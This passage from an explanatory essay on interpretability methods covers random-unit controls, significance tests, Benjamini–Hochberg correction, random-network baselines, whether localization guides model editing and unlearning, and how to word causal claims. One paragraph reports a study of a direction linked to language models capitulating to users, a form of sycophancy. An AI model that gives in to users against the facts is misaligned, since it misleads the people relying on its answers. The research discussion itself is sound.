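| Founders of companies | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

On three of the four topics, the random features removed the old answer more often than the selected ones. Only the appearance of the new answer distinguished the selected features from the random ones, and it appeared in only six of 90 swaps for books and four of 90 for painters. The random sets may have been disruptive partly because half of each swap was a twentyfold amplification, so these figures don't measure the damage from suppression alone.

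With the best strength and combination of features for each pair, the selected features produced the new capital in 72.8% of swaps. Birardi and Paulo report only 0.7% for random sets after similar tuning. This tuned figure is supposed to include the untuned runs, but the table gives 4.6% for untuned random sets. The two are hard to reconcile, so the untuned comparison is safer.

They also found that one of their controls was contaminated. The control amplified the most influential features, whatever their concept, to test whether influence alone explained the success. In 49 swaps toward Austin, amplifying the 200 most influential features appeared to succeed 82% of the time, as often as amplifying the concept groups. But the code had let the control use the concept labels to choose among its features. Without the labels, it succeeded 2% of the time.

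Comparison with random units can also refute a claim about where information is. Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers to read a speaker's diagnosis from selected neurons. The classifiers scored 0.92 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But classifiers trained on random neurons did about as well, and one that used only the words in the transcript scored 0.91. The selected neurons had an unusual influence on the answer, but they held about as much information about the diagnosis as random neurons did.

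### Comparing one set with many random sets

A single random set may happen to include an important unit or miss them all, so the experimenter needs many draws. Zhao and colleagues compared each selected set with its K random sets using

t = (x − ȳ) / (s√(1 + 1/K))

Here x is the effect of the selected set, and ȳ and s are the average and standard deviation of the random sets' effects. To test the contrast, each effect can be the target drop minus the unrelated drop. In the case with specific units, x is 24 − 8 = 16 and ȳ is 6 − 5 = 1. If s is 3 and K is 20, t is 15/3.07 = 4.9. A random set would differ this much from the average far less than once in a thousand draws.

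The formula tests whether the selected set would be unusual as another random draw. A common mistake is to test whether it differs from the average of the random sets, using the standard error s/√K, which is only 0.67 here. A random set with a difference of 4, one standard deviation above average, would then get a t of 4.5 and appear highly significant. The correct formula gives it a t of 0.98.

A test that doesn't assume a normal distribution counts how many random sets do at least as well:

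p = (1 + number of random sets with an effect at least as large) / (K + 1)

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With the five random sets that Issam and colleagues used, it is 1/6, or 0.17, so the test could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Five sets can still reveal a large difference, but they give a poor estimate of how much random sets vary.

### What the interval has to cover

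Confidence intervals should reflect variation in whatever the claim generalizes over. Suppose an experimenter tests five models on 1,000 prompts each, and ablation lowers accuracy by 20 points in one model and 0 in the others. The average drop is 4 points. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent might give an interval from 3 to 5, while treating the five models as the sample gives an interval from −7 to 15. The narrow interval applies to these five models on similar prompts and doesn't estimate how often other models would show the effect. Likewise, a claim about concepts in general requires a sample of concepts, because 1,000 prompts about Paris test only one city.

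If the claim is that particular units are special, the relevant variation is between sets of units. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) instead compares targeted with random ablations using paired tests over 100 examples. Zhao and colleagues checked how often a paired test over inputs gives false positives. They treated each random set in turn as the selected one, and 75 to 95% of them came out significant. Any two sets of neurons affect a deterministic network differently, so with enough inputs almost every difference is detectable.

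Whether a result would hold on new inputs still depends on how much it varies across inputs. Zhao and colleagues resampled their test recordings 2,000 times, and the four strongest sets had a stronger effect than every random set each time. Because some speakers had made several recordings, they also used each speaker's recordings for either selection or testing, never both. Splitting by recording would have let neurons that respond to a familiar voice pass the test. Han and colleagues tested each task's neurons only on other tasks, because an effect on the task used to select them would be trivial.

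### Correcting for many tests

Testing 24 sets at a threshold of 0.05 produces 1.2 false positives on average if none of the sets has a real effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false positive unlikely but misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The experimenter sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05/m, and treats it and all the smaller ones as significant.

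| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without correction, four of these five results would count as findings. With Bonferroni, only the first would.

A correction for multiple tests should count the tests the experimenter abandoned. Zhao and colleagues excluded 20 of 32 combinations of model and input format, mostly because the models answered unreliably. When they counted all 64 possible sets instead of 24, at least five of their seven findings remained significant. Correction also increases the number of random sets a counting test needs. For one result among 24 to pass on its own, p must be at most 0.05/24, which requires at least 479 random sets.

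### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, but that this correction is only part of the solution.

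One of its experiments trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the real model did significantly better than the copies. A random network still turns different words into different activity, so a probe can learn which words occur in positive reviews. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have missed this, even after correcting for the number of tests, because their advantage over guessing was large.

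Comparison with a random network can be a demanding test because it measures only what the trained layers add. In BERT, probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers, although the other layers also contain that information. Much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

Causal methods are not immune. The paper cites work in which searches for circuits and tests of causal abstraction produced explanations of random networks, and Makelov and colleagues' direction in a randomized MLP is a similar case. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, which answer different questions:

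| Alternative | Question |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Would any network with this design give the result? |
| Trained word vectors, random layers | Is the information already in the words? |
| Random weights in one block | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Random rotation of the activity | Does the result depend on these particular units or directions? |
| Shuffled labels | Would the method find units for a meaningless concept? |
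| A partly trained copy | Does the result depend on later training? |

Untrained networks are most useful for checking localizers, probes and learned directions. For example, Issam and colleagues measured how much the grammar units of different models overlapped, using the overlap between untrained models as a baseline. Untrained networks are less useful for ablation because they have no abilities for it to remove. For ablation, the experimenter can instead shuffle the labels, rerun the localizer and ablate the units it selects. Unlike random sets, these units reflect the localizer's biases, such as a tendency to select highly variable units.

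*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several explanations can fit the same evidence, a problem that none of these comparisons solves. Suppose units A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A reproduces the network's behavior perfectly, and so does keeping only B, so more prompts or random draws can't distinguish the two explanations. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, which the explanation using only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation using only A in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both units. In a large network, the experimenter usually doesn't know which interventions would separate the candidates, and the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that still fit.

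## From a measured effect to a claim about the concept

An experimenter who ablates some neurons and measures lower accuracy on plural verbs may want to conclude that these neurons represent plural number. That conclusion is a claim about how the network normally works, and it needs more evidence than the measured drop, even after the controls have ruled out chance and general damage. The amount of additional evidence needed depends on the pattern of results.

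| Ablation | Amplification | Claim supported | Explanations that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms only the target | Produces only the target | On inputs like those tested, the network depends on the units, and activating them can produce the concept | The units carry something that usually accompanies the concept, or other units do the same job |
| Harms only the target | Has no effect, or disturbs everything | The network depends on the units for the target behavior | The units need others that the input leaves inactive, they supply only a precondition, or the strength was wrong |
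| Harms everything | Produces only the target | Activating the units can produce the concept | The units also do general work, or the ablation created an unnatural state |
| Harms everything | Has no effect, or disturbs everything | The network needs the units for something | The units have nothing to do with the concept |
| Has no effect | Produces only the target | Activating the units can produce the concept | The network normally uses other units, coverage was low, or backups compensated |
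| Has no effect | Has no effect, or disturbs everything | The test found no role at this coverage and strength | Coverage was low, backups compensated, or the experimenter chose the wrong positions or values |

A finding that an intervention affects "only the target" covers only the tasks tested. In a small set of tasks, an effect that looks specific may come from a more general function that only one of them depends on.

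### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of brain research to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. For some of the rest, removal stopped only one game.

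No transistor on the chip is specialized for a game, even when Donkey Kong alone needs one transistor and Space Invaders alone needs another, a pattern called a double dissociation. Each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as addition, that one game happens to depend on. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, at every step. Minimal pairs serve a similar purpose in language models. Testing closely related tasks also helps. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that removing "theory-of-mind" units hurt entity tracking about as much as it hurt theory-of-mind tasks.

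The chip is an extreme case, since nearly half of its transistors are essential to everything it does. Jonas and Kording also only tested removing transistors. Amplification would probably have exposed the error, because switching on one transistor wouldn't make the processor start Donkey Kong, whereas activating one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B did make it recall facts about Obama.

### Readable, used and editable

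Researchers who say that a concept is "located" in part of a network may mean that it is readable, used or editable there. The concept is readable if a classifier can recover it from that part's activity. It is used if intervening on that part changes the relevant behavior. It is editable if changing that part's weights changes how the network handles the concept, with little effect on anything else.

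Suppose neurons A and B both have an activity of 1 when a prompt mentions the Louvre and 0 otherwise. A adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", while B's output weights are all zero.

| Test | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Does its activity reveal that the prompt mentions the Louvre? | Yes | Yes |
| Does zeroing it lower the logit of "Paris"? | Yes, by 3 | No |
| Can new output weights make the model answer "Rome"? | Yes | Yes, by adding 5 to "Rome" |

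Editing B makes the model answer "Rome", although the model wasn't using B. A still adds 3 to "Paris", so removing the edit would restore the old answer.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to decide where to apply ROME, a method that writes a new fact into a model by changing one MLP weight matrix. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption behind this choice. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, then used ROME at nine different layers to replace each right answer with a false one. They measured success as

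rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before)

If the edit raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98 = 0.5.

If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to overwrite there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

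A relationship would have been hard to detect in this test, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute, much as neuron B overrides A. They think tracing can still correctly identify where a model carries factual information, because the best place to edit is a separate question.

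A successful intervention is also weak evidence of where a concept is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. With a standard steering method, intervening on these heads gave very different results from intervening on 16 random ones. The researchers then searched for the best possible intervention at each set of heads, and the random heads often did just as well. Random units in amplification tests therefore need as much tuning as the candidates. However, an optimized intervention may work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the subspace illusion, so the result doesn't show that the model spreads truthfulness evenly over its heads.

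### Evidence that location still matters

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that localization can guide editing if it finds the right stage of recall. In this account, some MLP layers first look up facts about the subject and add them to the residual stream. Later components extract the requested fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that score a component by its effect on the output, such as causal tracing, may favor the extraction stage. An edit there changes the answer but can leave the fact in the stream, so a differently worded question may still elicit it.

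For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they identified the lookup layers as those where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose rapidly. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the MLPs that feed the extraction components. They then fine-tuned the lookup layers to replace the old answers, and compared this with fine-tuning the same number of parameters chosen by other methods.

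Guo and colleagues tested whether the old facts survived by asking multiple-choice questions, and by retraining each model on half of the original facts and checking whether the other half returned. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits to the lookup layers were the most robust. Edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. This fits with the results of Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer, since edits in many places can do that. Location seems to matter more when the aim is to remove the fact. However, Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers partly by hand, with a different procedure for each dataset.

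Nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores a fact, and comparing two localizers shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore built models in which they controlled where the facts were stored. They trained 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

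Current unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but they targeted the right weights very poorly, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple method to the right weights, the method erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. This is strong evidence that the correct location can matter, but only for models whose training confined each fact to known weights. Ordinary training may spread a fact much more widely. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a middle position, using evidence about location as one input when choosing which weights to update.

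### The outcome limits the claim

An ablation can have a large effect inside a network without a matching effect on behavior. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracks how well the residual stream distinguishes two classes of text, such as credible and non-credible statements, at each layer:

separation = distance between the two classes' average activities / typical spread within a class

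Henry looked for layers where separation peaks, then removed the direction between the two averages. This reduced separation for the concept of temporal order in the small model Pythia-1.4B by 46.5% at one peak and 77.5% at another.

Part of any such reduction is automatic. If the class averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), removing the direction (1, 0) moves both to (0, 1), so the separation at that layer falls to zero whether or not the network uses the concept. Henry acknowledges that only the reduction that persists to the final layer is informative.

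A behavioral pilot in a companion study avoided this circularity by measuring next-token predictions. In 27 of 28 models, removing the concept's direction had an effect specific to that direction. But removing it at a peak layer had no greater effect than removing it at a matched control layer. The pilot therefore supports the claim that these directions influence the output, but not that the peaks are especially important places to intervene. Henry first published the framework in May 2026 and corrected it in August. The corrected version confirms none of the framework's seven original predictions.

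A weak effect can also lead researchers to wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use a concept. In Gemma 2 models, removing a single direction had only a weak effect, but activation patching recovered the concept almost completely. Henry attributes the weak effect to the method, because removing one direction can't remove a concept that is spread over many.

Ablation can also change which cases count toward an outcome. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies a direction linked to models giving in to a user. Removing it also changed the models' first answers, before they had any chance to give in. The researchers therefore compared only questions that a model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. This comparison is fairer, but it limits the claim to those questions, which are probably easier. To check for general disturbance,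 they also removed a direction that had failed their validation tests.

### A silent output

A network may still contain a concept that has disappeared from its output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this by training small autoencoders, which compress 16 features into 4 numbers and reconstruct them, to stop reporting one feature while still reporting the others. Each output is max(0, score + bias). If the score is 0.6 when the feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent, a bias of −0.8 makes the output 0 in both cases. Changing the bias to 0 gives outputs of 0.6 and 0.2, so the feature is detectable again.

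They measured detection by the probability that an input with the feature gets a higher output than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.505 after suppression and rose to 0.815 when the one bias was restored, compared with about 0.85 before suppression in a similar set of networks. The recovery was only partial, since the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs with the feature when the threshold was set to allow about 1% false alarms.

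A larger output alone would have been misleading evidence of recovery. Replacing each negative score with its absolute value also made the output respond again, but detection fell to 0.159 because the output was usually higher when the feature was absent. A recovery test therefore needs inputs both with and without the concept.

Samanta and colleagues had frozen the part of the network that compresses the features, so the information was bound to survive there. When they let that part train at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias no longer helped, and detection was 0.501. A linear probe's score on the compressed activity fell from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible classifiers could still find traces of the feature. The output can therefore show no sign of a feature whether the signal inside the network is nearly intact or badly weakened. Before claiming that an ablation or an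 edit removed a concept from a language model, an experimenter should also probe later layers and try to recover the behavior.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit the same results in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps.

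Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the activity of each circuit's neurons fitted 536 different assignments of logical operations to those neurons. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

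When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer interpretations for the same reason, but nobody can search one exhaustively. A circuit only had to work alone to be counted, and a completeness test would probably exclude some of them. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed a causal test.

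Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which circuit is right, because a rival may need only one more neuron. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is to predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. But if several circuits pass the same tests, an experimenter can't claim that the circuit they found is the only one that performs the task.

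### Wording the claim

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often use stronger language than their evidence supports. They compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods used, and found that about half of the claims could be read as going beyond the evidence. This is a rough estimate, because it depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues use refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, to illustrate the problem.

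| Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activity | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Adding a direction makes the model refuse | The direction can be used to control refusal | The model has an internal variable for refusal along this direction |

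To support the claim about an internal variable, they recommend testing whether the direction works on different kinds of prompt, leaves other concepts unaffected, and combines predictably with the model's other computations.

They also argue that necessity is a claim about individual cases (the output on this prompt would have been different without the units) and that average effects can't establish it. For a specific ablation, though, the experimenter can rerun the same prompt and see whether the output changes. The rerun doesn't settle which other parts of the network to hold fixed, or whether removing the units' information in another way would have had the same effect.

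Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, take a more pragmatic view and judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is useful only if it carries over to others, and that it often doesn't. For example, some model edits fail when the question is reworded, and probes can fail on new kinds of text. A precise causal claim helps researchers work out which conditions to check before relying on the method elsewhere.

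Huang gives an example of careful wording. After finding attention heads in GPT-2 small that mattered for a copying task, Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model, and again found an effect that held on new data and exceeded the matched controls. Huang concludes only that the procedure worked in a second model, not that the two models share a mechanism or that a particular head has the same role in both.
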